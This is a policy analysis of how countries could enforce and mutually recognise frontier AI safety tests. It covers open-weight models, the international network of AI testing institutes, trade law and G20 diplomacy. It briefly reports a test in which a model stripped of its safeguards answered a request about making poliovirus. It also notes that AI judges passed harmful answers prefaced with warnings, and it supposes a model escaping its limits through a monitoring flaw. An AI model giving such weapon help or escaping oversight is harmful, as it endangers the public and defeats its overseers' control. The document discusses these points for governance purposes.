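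Reynolds's warning covers two possible losses. British customers might lose a product if a developer decides that compliance costs more than the market is worth. That seems unlikely for a duty modelled on the EU's, and more likely for one that lets British officials delay a launch. The other loss would be AISI's access to unreleased American models, which officials fear a new regulator could put at risk, according to a Guardian report that Constantin cites. Companies give that access voluntarily and could become more guarded if AISI's findings led to penalties. But the Trump administration has already cut off access once, when Britain had no frontier AI law, so avoiding a law doesn't guarantee access.

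### Have companies withheld products because of rules?

Companies have certainly kept AI products out of some markets and cited regulation as the reason. The best-known cases come from Europe.

| Product | Law at issue | What the company did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | Privacy | OpenAI blocked Italian users after an order from the privacy regulator | Returned after about four weeks with an age check and more control over personal data |
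| Google's Bard in the EU, 2023 | Privacy | Google launched in the United States and Britain first | Reached the EU about four months later |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones in the EU, 2024 | Competition | Apple left the EU out of the first release | Arrived about five months later |
| Meta's Llama models that process images, 2024 | Mainly privacy | Meta withheld them from the EU and wrote the exclusion into the licence | Exclusion continued in later versions |

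Three of the four products arrived within months. A delay that long matters when models improve this fast, but it is far from the permanent loss Reynolds described. None of the cases involved a duty to test a model for dangerous abilities, and all of them predate the EU's duties for frontier models. They are therefore better evidence that companies will delay a launch over legal trouble than that they would abandon a market over safety tests.

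Meta's case suggests that uncertainty about how regulators will apply a law can matter more than how strict the law is. The company planned to offer the same models in Britain, where privacy law was nearly identical, because it found British regulators more predictable. Companies have an incentive to blame regulators for products that were late anyway, so their explanations deserve some caution.

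Meta has gone further over payments for news. It blocked news on Facebook in Australia for about a week in 2021, until the government agreed to amend its bill, and began a much longer block in Canada in 2023. These blocks show that a company will withdraw a service from a mid-sized country when the service is worth little to it and it fears setting a precedent. But Meta withdrew only one feature and kept the rest of its business running, whereas a frontier developer that withdrew its model would give up its main product there.

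A developer's own safety tests can also keep a model off the market, with no foreign rule involved. In September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its Astra 6.1 model because internal testing had shown that the model did not meet safety standards, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OpenAI Cancels Release of Newest Model Due to Safety Concerns* (2026). Showing that a national testing law kept a model out of a country would require evidence that the developer released the model elsewhere but withheld it there because of the law.

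### A company with no local office

A fine is hard to collect from a company with no staff, bank account or property in the country. Clearview AI, an American firm that built a face-recognition database from photographs on the internet, is the standard example. Privacy regulators in France, Italy and Greece each fined it €20 million in 2022. A year later the French regulator added €5.2 million because the company had not complied. American courts generally don't enforce other countries' fines, so a foreign regulator has little to seize if the company's assets are in the United States.

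South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, requires a foreign AI company with no address or office in Korea to appoint a representative there if it exceeds certain thresholds, such as a million daily Korean users or 1 trillion won in annual revenue. The representative submits the company's safety documents to the government, and the law treats the representative's violations as the company's own. The EU AI Act has a similar requirement for foreign providers of general-purpose models, whose representatives must keep the technical documentation available for the AI Office.

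A local representative gives officials someone to question and a place to deliver an order, so a company can't ignore their letters. But the company's money and engineers can stay abroad. Korea's maximum fine for failing to appoint a representative is 30 million won (about $20,000), or 0.003% of revenue for a company at the revenue threshold. The government also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

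Regulators have more leverage when they act through local businesses that the foreign company depends on. In February 2025 South Korea's privacy regulator had new downloads of the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek suspended in the country's app stores. DeepSeek, which had just appointed a local representative under Korean privacy law, admitted shortcomings and changed its practices, and downloads resumed in April. A government can also forbid its own departments to buy from a company, tell banks to stop payments to it, or order internet providers to block its service. Blocking is the crudest of these measures, because users can get around it with a VPN and law-abiding customers lose a useful product.

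### Pressure from Washington

A foreign government that penalises an American developer may also face pressure from the American government. In February 2025 President Trump signed a memorandum threatening tariffs in response to foreign digital taxes, fines and regulations that his administration considered unfair to American companies. In June he broke off trade talks with Canada over its digital services tax, and Canada dropped the tax within days. In August he threatened to impose tariffs and limit exports of American chips to countries that kept such taxes and rules. In a trade statement that November, South Korea promised that its digital rules would not discriminate against American companies.

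Export limits would especially hurt a country that wants to run AI on its own soil. This helps explain Reynolds's caution, since a law could harm car exporters or data centres even if OpenAI and Anthropic complied without complaint. The comparison of V, G and L leaves out this harm because the foreign government bears it, not the developer.

American pressure against these rules has limits. In 2026 the EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems but kept its duties for frontier models. A duty that applies equally to American, Chinese and European developers is easier to defend in a trade dispute than a tax aimed at large American firms. Several American states now impose similar duties, and the US government would find it awkward to call an Australian requirement to report incidents extortion when California has one, although the administration has also opposed some state AI laws.

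### Why open-weight models are the hard case

Everything so far assumes that the developer has something to lose in the country that makes the rule. A developer that gives away its model's weights may have no sales there, so V could be close to zero. People there may still use the model, because they can run it without the developer serving their country.

A model with 400 billion parameters, compressed to half a byte each, takes up 200 gigabytes. It fits on a pocket-sized drive and can be downloaded in under half an hour over a fast home connection of one gigabit per second. Each copy works as well as the original and can be copied again. If a test later shows that the model is dangerous, the developer cannot delete the copies other people hold.

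When Italy's privacy regulator questioned DeepSeek in January 2025, the company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The regulator ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, and the app disappeared from Italian app stores, but anyone in Italy could still download the model's weights. Meta's licence terms likewise forbid Europeans to use certain Llama models but do not stop them from downloading the models.

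The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed models. An ability that alarms testers in a closed model may therefore be available for download within a year. The House of Commons committee notes that Chinese developers in particular are releasing more open-weight models, which are cheap and easy to adopt.

Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that compulsory reviews will have no force unless governments can restrict open-weight models that fail them. It describes a test in which Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI asked a Chinese open-weight model, with its safeguards removed, how to make poliovirus to start a pandemic. The model answered, which shows that the original safeguards no longer provided protection, though it doesn't prove that a beginner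 could succeed in the laboratory.

*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes releasing weights in tiers, with wider access for models that developers have shown to be safe and restrictions where there is a credible threat. A developer or its home government could sensibly adopt this policy, but a foreign government can enforce it only if the developer has other business that government can penalise. Alibaba, which sells cloud computing abroad, has something to lose from an EU fine based on its worldwide turnover, while a start-up with no foreign customers has very little.

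NTIA's *Policy Approaches*, part of a 2024 US government study, warned that limits on publishing model weights could hinder safety research and push investment and talent to more permissive countries. A country that acts alone may lose researchers and still receive dangerous models from abroad.

### Duties on hosts, cloud firms and deployers

A government that cannot enforce its rules against a foreign developer can still regulate businesses that handle the model within its borders. Most people download weights from a few large hosting sites, such as Hugging Face. A law could require hosts to check for a test report before listing a very capable model, and to remove one that an authority has found dangerous. This would stop casual users from getting the model and slow its spread, but determined users would find copies on file-sharing networks. Hosts also see only what people upload, and NTIA's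 *Public Safety* points out that modifications to a downloaded model are difficult to monitor unless the person who made them publishes the result.

Large models need expensive hardware, which most people would have to rent from cloud firms. The 200-gigabyte model above needs at least three data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. A government could forbid cloud firms in its territory from offering a banned model as a ready-made service, and could require them to verify the identity of customers who rent many chips. Making them find out which model a customer runs on rented chips would be harder, since that could mean inspecting confidential work. Customers could also rent chips abroad, and smaller models run on an ordinary computer.

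Duties on deployers, the organisations that use a model in their work, are the easiest to enforce, because regulators can locate a hospital or bank and revoke its licence. The European Commission's guidelines already shift some responsibility to companies that use a developer's model. If a developer clearly excludes the EU from a model's distribution, a company that builds the model into a product for the EU market takes on the developer's duties. So does a company that retrains a model using more than a third of the original computation. Small firms can rarely test a frontier model properly, so in practice such a rule encourages them to choose models whose developers have done the testing. Even developers of open-weight models then have a commercial reason to comply if they want businesses to adopt their models.

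These measures can keep an untested model out of hospitals, banks and government offices, where accidents could harm many people. They do little to stop a criminal who has the model file and his own hardware. Only a check before the model is published can prevent such misuse, and the developer's home government is usually best placed to require one.

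## Could countries rely on one another's tests?

A test in the developer's home country helps people abroad only if their own governments can rely on the result. Otherwise each government has to repeat it. If ten governments each took two weeks, one after another, they would delay the launch by 20 weeks, and at the rate METR measured, models' time horizons would more than double in the meantime. They could all test at once, but then ten agencies would have access to an unreleased model with its safeguards off, and a spy would need to break into only one of them.

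### How mutual recognition works

Governments met this problem long ago with goods such as radios and medicines. Many settled on mutual recognition, which has four parts:

1. Comparable requirements. The countries adopt the same rules, or agree that their different rules protect people equally well. In a weaker version each keeps its own rules, and a laboratory in the exporting country tests to the importing country's.
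2. Accredited testers. A national body checks that each laboratory has competent staff and gets the right answer on samples whose properties are already known. The national bodies then check one another.
3. Accepted reports. The importing country's regulator treats a foreign report as if its own laboratory had written it.
4. A way to withdraw trust. A regulator can challenge a report, suspend a laboratory or leave the agreement.

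Building confidence in another country's testers can take a long time. The United States and the European Union agreed in 1998 to accept each other's inspections of medicine factories, but American officials first wanted to assess the inspectors of every EU country, and they did not finish until 2019.

Countries have little basis so far for relying on one another's tests of frontier AI. The laws of Europe, California and China require such different things that a European regulator, for example, could learn almost nothing from a Chinese filing number about whether a model could help with weapons. There is also no established scheme for accrediting laboratories that test for dangerous abilities.

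### What the 737 MAX did to trust in American certificates

Aviation regulators rely on one another more than most regulators do. Under an agreement in force since 2011, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) fully certifies a new Boeing design, and its European counterpart, EASA, then "validates" the certificate. EASA studies the points where European rules differ and the features that are new or especially important to safety, and accepts the FAA's findings on the rest. The roles reverse for an Airbus, and each regulator audits samples of the other's work.

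EASA and many other regulators had accepted the 737 MAX in this way, so when the FAA missed the danger in the aircraft's flight-control system, most of them missed it too. After the second crash, on 10 March 2019, much of the world grounded the aircraft without waiting for the FAA. China acted on 11 March, the EU on 12 March and the FAA on 13 March. A panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators, including China's, later found that the FAA had not known enough about how the flight-control system worked.

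The FAA cleared the redesigned aircraft in November 2020. EASA reviewed the flight controls itself, ran its own test flights and approved the aircraft in January 2021. Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights with it until January 2023. EASA's director said the agency would examine future American designs more closely, but EASA kept the agreement and still accepts many of the FAA's findings.

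The system survived because regulators could withdraw trust from one aircraft without abandoning the whole arrangement, and because EASA had engineers who could do the work themselves. A country that gave up its own AI testers to rely on America's would have no testers of its own to fall back on.

A country that relies on another's tests can also repeat its mistakes. Suppose a test has a one-in-five chance of missing a dangerous ability. If a second agency runs its own independent test, the chance that both miss it is one in 25. If the second agency only reads the first one's report, the chance is still one in five. Real testers use similar methods and miss some of the same dangers, so a second test would help less than this example suggests. It would probably still be worth running for the few results on which a release depends. Countries could accept one another's routine tests and divide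 the work of repeating the critical ones.

### The institutes' joint tests

The agencies most likely to test on one another's behalf already belong to a network, whose ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. The members founded it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and made the United Kingdom its coordinator, as announced in the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The American member, CAISI, has promised to "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network, according to NIST (2026), its parent agency.

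The network ran a pilot on Meta's Llama 3.1 in 2024 and has since run two larger exercises. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes one on chatbots' safeguards. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes one on agents. The agent exercise had one part on fraud and leaks of private information and another, led by Britain, on hacking. Both papers list every member except the United States as a participant. The table covers the chatbot exercise and the first part of the agent exercise.

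| | Chatbots | Agents: fraud and leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Models tested | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B), both open-weight | One larger closed model and one smaller open-weight model |
| Languages | Ten, including Cantonese, Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu | Nine, with Hindi added and Cantonese and Malay dropped |
| Material | More than 6,000 newly translated prompts on crime, privacy, intellectual property and jailbreaks | 156 tasks in each language, with simulated tools |
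| Average share of safe results | 85.1% for one model, 73.7% for the other | About 46% for one model, 23% for the other |
| Disagreement between human and AI judges | Up to 18.9% of cases, in Japanese | 15% to 41%, depending on the judge and the language |

Singapore ran the main tests in both columns, and the other institutes mostly scored the answers. In the chatbot exercise, Singapore ran the English test three times and the Japanese test twice, and considered the results consistent enough to use a single run. Japan and Australia also ran the Japanese and Mandarin tests, with the same settings but slightly different computing set-ups. In the agent exercise, South Korea varied the "temperature", a setting that controls how random a model's output is, and ran the tests five times at each setting. It found no significant difference in how safely the agents behaved.

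The scoring was much less stable. AI judges often passed answers that opened with a warning and then gave harmful advice, while human judges failed them. Judges also disagreed about agents that began a malicious task and then paused to ask a question. These differences are large enough to reverse a verdict. If people pass 46% of an agent's runs and an AI judge disagrees with them in 30% of cases, the AI judge's pass rate could be anywhere from 16% to 76%. The AI judges were usually more lenient than people, though stricter in Mandarin, so the errors don't simply cancel out. If countries accepted reports from either kind of judge, a developer could choose the one more likely to pass its model.

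Some human annotators were also inconsistent, changing their minds when they saw the same prompt again, and others avoided hard cases by marking them "not applicable". Sometimes the law differed between countries. Canada's team pointed out that a prompt about copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* was no longer a test of misuse under Canadian law, because the copyright had expired there in 2016. In Britain it lasts until the end of 2035. Competent testers in the two countries could therefore correctly give opposite verdicts on the same answer.

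Small samples add to the problem. At a pass rate of 46%, two testers who each drew 156 tasks from the same large pool could get scores 11 points apart by chance. Seah and colleagues therefore treat their figures as indicative, and rating the models was not the main aim of either exercise.

The results suggest that institutes can share the work of running a test sooner than they can rely on one another's judgment of the results. These findings are less informative about frontier risks. Scoring a capture-the-flag task should cause fewer disputes than judging a conversation, because the task has one right answer. But elicitation matters far more, and institutes with different budgets and scaffolds may get very different scores. A proper trial of reproducibility would have several institutes test the same model with the same written method, without seeing one another's work, and would compare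 their scores.

Some members are also better placed than others to check a result, because a country that only marks answers produced elsewhere has to trust whoever produced them. According to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), Kenya scored the Kiswahili answers in the chatbot exercise and wrote the analysis of them, but it did not choose the models or define the measures. The paper found no record of Kenya having a right to repeat the test. Kenya had a larger part in the agent exercise, for which it wrote ten fraud tasks and their tools.

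The network has started to write down common methods. According to AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, its members agree that an evaluation should in principle be repeatable, but not on how flexible a template for reports should be. The network's first guide to good practice, finished around the time of a July 2026 meeting in Seoul, covers choosing benchmarks, making results comparable and eliciting a model's full ability. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) also summarises a Canadian paper that favours openness except for test data on hacking and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. Withholding this data is sensible, but it means outsiders will find it hardest to repeat the tests that matter most. The institutes would have to share the data among themselves in confidence.

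### What world trade rules require

The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, in force since 1995, requires members to accept one another's test results "whenever possible", provided they are satisfied that the foreign procedure gives equivalent assurance. It also forbids technical rules that treat foreign products worse than domestic ones, or that restrict trade more than is needed for a legitimate aim such as safety or national security. Members must base their rules on relevant international standards unless those would be ineffective or inappropriate, and must let other members comment on drafts that could significantly affect trade.

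A country could probably defend a rule that required every developer above the same threshold to have its models tested for dangerous abilities. It would struggle to defend a rule that let domestic companies use any competent laboratory but sent foreign companies to a single government office with a long queue. Governments have a duty to accept foreign test results, but they can refuse a result if they aren't satisfied with the procedure, and no AI tester has a record long enough to make such a refusal look unreasonable.

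The agreement covers only products, such as a robot or a medical scanner with a model inside it. A model on a foreign server that answers requests over the internet is more naturally a service, which falls under a separate treaty, the General Agreement on Trade in Services. Many of that treaty's obligations apply only to the sectors each country has agreed to open. It allows countries to recognise one another's certificates for service suppliers, but they must give other members a fair chance to negotiate similar terms. Britain and the United States could make an arrangement between themselves, for example, but might have to hear Japan's case for joining. Downloaded weights don't fit neatly under either treaty, because governments have never settled whether a file sent over the internet counts as a good.

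Enforcement is weak too. The WTO's appeals body has had too few judges to hear cases since December 2019, so a government that loses a dispute can generally block the ruling by appealing. Both treaties also have exceptions for essential security interests. World trade law is therefore more useful as a model for writing fair AI rules than as a way to force countries to accept one another's tests.

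### Certifying countries instead of companies

Robert Trager and colleagues made a more ambitious proposal in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). An International AI Organization would set minimum standards for how states supervise their AI developers. It would examine each state's laws and regulators and certify the states that met the standards. National regulators would still license and inspect the developers. Members would ban imports of goods whose supply chains used AI from uncertified countries, and could stop selling those countries specialised chips. A state might have to enforce both bans to keep its certificate. The scheme would not cover military AI.

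This would give small countries bargaining power they lack alone. A developer can afford to leave a market worth $40 million a year, but 25 such markets together are worth $1 billion a year. The international inspectors would audit regulators rather than laboratories, so they would need to see fewer of a company's secrets.

The proposal borrows from aviation, shipping and finance. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits how well states oversee their airlines, and the United States makes similar judgements. In May 2021 the FAA decided that Mexico's regulator fell short of international standards. Mexican airlines could keep their existing American routes but not add new ones until the FAA restored the rating in September 2023. In finance, the Financial Action Task Force reviews countries' controls on money laundering and publishes a "grey list" of those with serious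 weaknesses. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, an International Monetary Fund paper (Kida and Paetzold, 2021), estimated that a listing cut the flow of foreign capital into a country by an average of 7.6% of its GDP. Outside pressure on a regulator can be expensive enough to get a government's attention.

It works less well on powerful countries. In 2016 the task force found serious gaps in American rules on who owns companies, but it never put the United States on its list. Most frontier developers are in the United States and China, and a group of countries that refused to certify either would have to give up most of the world's best AI. Importers would also find the ban on goods hard to apply, because a customs officer can't tell whether an engineer used an uncertified chatbot to design a pump. A ban that included such goods would cover much of world trade. Because military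 AI is excluded, a government could also move its most dangerous projects into a defence programme.

A certificate also needs a standard behind it. Aviation had decades of accident investigations to draw on, whereas AI testers still disagree about how to score an agent. An early certificate might confirm only that a country has a law and an office to enforce it. Even so, the scheme could deter a developer from moving to a country with no rules, because that country would have much more to lose from exclusion than the United States would. Deterring such moves seems a more realistic use of the scheme than disciplining either of the two leading powers.

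### The G20 and the Manchester Compact

Diplomats are working on something looser. Ministers of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China, met in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, on 1 and 2 September 2026. Geo News' *US urges hands-off approach to AI regulation at G20 tech meeting* (2026) reports that the American hosts urged them to avoid creating new AI rules. In their joint statement, the ministers asked each government to make its own policies and "preserve national sovereignty in the governance of emerging technologies", though they left room for talks between countries. The statement contains no commitment to test frontier models. The ministers also adopted the "Carolina Principles", which favour existing rules for each sector and reserve new ones for problems those rules cannot address. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes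 with Consensus Statement* (2026) quotes Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, calling the outcome a "historic moment of unity".

The text leaves some room for mutual recognition. Ministers agreed that technical standards should not create unnecessary obstacles to trade, which echoes the WTO agreement. They encouraged members to "advance measurement science for AI" and saw potential for AI tools to reduce duplicate testing, though the passage on duplicate testing concerns products in many sectors, not tests of AI models.

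Three weeks later, Andy Burnham asked for much more in his first speech to the UN General Assembly as Britain's prime minister, calling for "a single set of global principles and standards" on transparency and safety (Koopman, 2026, *UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency*). Hours earlier, President Trump had rejected what he called a "globalist scheme" to control AI. Burnham's model was the response to the 2008 financial crisis, when G20 governments agreed on common principles and each put them into its own law. This approach is easier to reconcile with the September statement than a treaty with an international regulator would be.

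Burnham set out the proposed Manchester Compact on 30 November. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers tell governments and the public about the risks and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
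4. AI serves the public good, for example in science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of "bad actors".

AISI is to publish details of new international standards for discussion before the G20 leaders meet in Miami in December. Britain then takes over the G20 presidency for 2027 and hopes to reach agreement that year. In the meantime, Burnham has offered AISI's expertise to other countries, which could help those with no testers of their own.

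The third guardrail, which depends most on countries trusting one another's tests, is still vague. Burnham told a parliamentary committee that the experts might be "embedded within the AI labs", according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). The official list of guardrails doesn't mention embedding, and neither version specifies who would choose the experts, whether they could be foreign, or what would happen if they found a problem.

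The G20 works by consensus, so either the United States or China could block the compact. An agreement without them would leave out most frontier developers. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026), citing Politico, reports that Burnham believes Britain's relations with Washington, Beijing and Brussels make it an "honest broker". But Britain has no binding testing rule of its own to offer as an example.

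China's objections would probably differ from America's. At Chapel Hill its vice-minister of commerce, Jiang Chenghua, supported international AI standards but wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for them, according to Yicai's *二十国集团创新部长会议在美国北卡罗来纳州举行* (2026). He also described open source as inherent to AI's development. That is hard to reconcile with the fourth guardrail, because a developer that publishes a model's weights cannot keep them from anyone. To be acceptable to both governments, a compact might have to exclude open-weight models or cover them in very general terms.

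All three governments support some work on technical standards or measurement. This is much less ambitious than Burnham's goal, but it gives negotiators a starting point.

### What could rivals accept?

Rival governments could share test methods, exchange results, or inspect each other's developers. Each option would reveal a different amount about what a country's AI can do.

Rival countries have compared methods before, on the far more sensitive subject of nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed for years about how to measure explosions under a treaty they signed in 1974. In 1988 each country exploded a nuclear device at its own test site while the other's scientists measured the blast with their own equipment. The experiment helped the two governments settle on a method, and the treaty came into force in 1990.

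An AI version could be much simpler. American, British and Chinese testers could run the same tasks on the same open-weight model, without needing anyone's permission to use it, and compare scores. The exercise would reveal little about any country's best models, but an unusually high score would show that a country's testers were good at drawing out a model's abilities, so a government might hold back. It would be safer to begin with older hacking challenges and shared rules for reporting the number of attempts, the budget and the tools. Detailed methods for biological tests should not be exchanged, since they could help somebody make a weapon.

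Exchanging results is harder. A rival can do some of its own testing on a model already on sale, so a shared report reveals relatively little. But from a result for an unreleased model, a foreign military might learn how far ahead its competitor is, and that the competitor can now break into a defended network for a few hundred dollars. The two sides could instead tell each other only whether a model had crossed an agreed threshold. Learning that it had might still make the other side hurry to catch up, and neither side could easily check a claim that it hadn't.

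Accident reports look more promising. If a model escapes its limits because of a flaw in a common type of monitoring, developers in the other country may be using monitoring with the same flaw. A report can explain the failure without describing everything the model can do. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1971 to notify each other at once of any accident that might set off a nuclear weapon, because each feared that the other would mistake it for an attack. A runaway AI agent that broke into a foreign power station could also be mistaken for an attack.

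Inspection would give the strongest assurance but would also reveal the most about a developer. Inspectors inside its offices could learn how many chips it has, how it trains its models and where its security is weak. The Chemical Weapons Convention addresses a similar problem with "managed access", which lets a country cover equipment or restrict inspectors' routes while they look for evidence of a violation. It also allows any member to demand a short-notice inspection of another, but no member has done so in nearly three decades. Sealed hardware and records of chip use might one day let inspectors check a claim without seeing a model's weights, but both are unproven between rival states. Until then, the United States and China are unlikely to let each other's inspectors into their leading laboratories. A team from countries that neither regards as a competitor would have a better chance.
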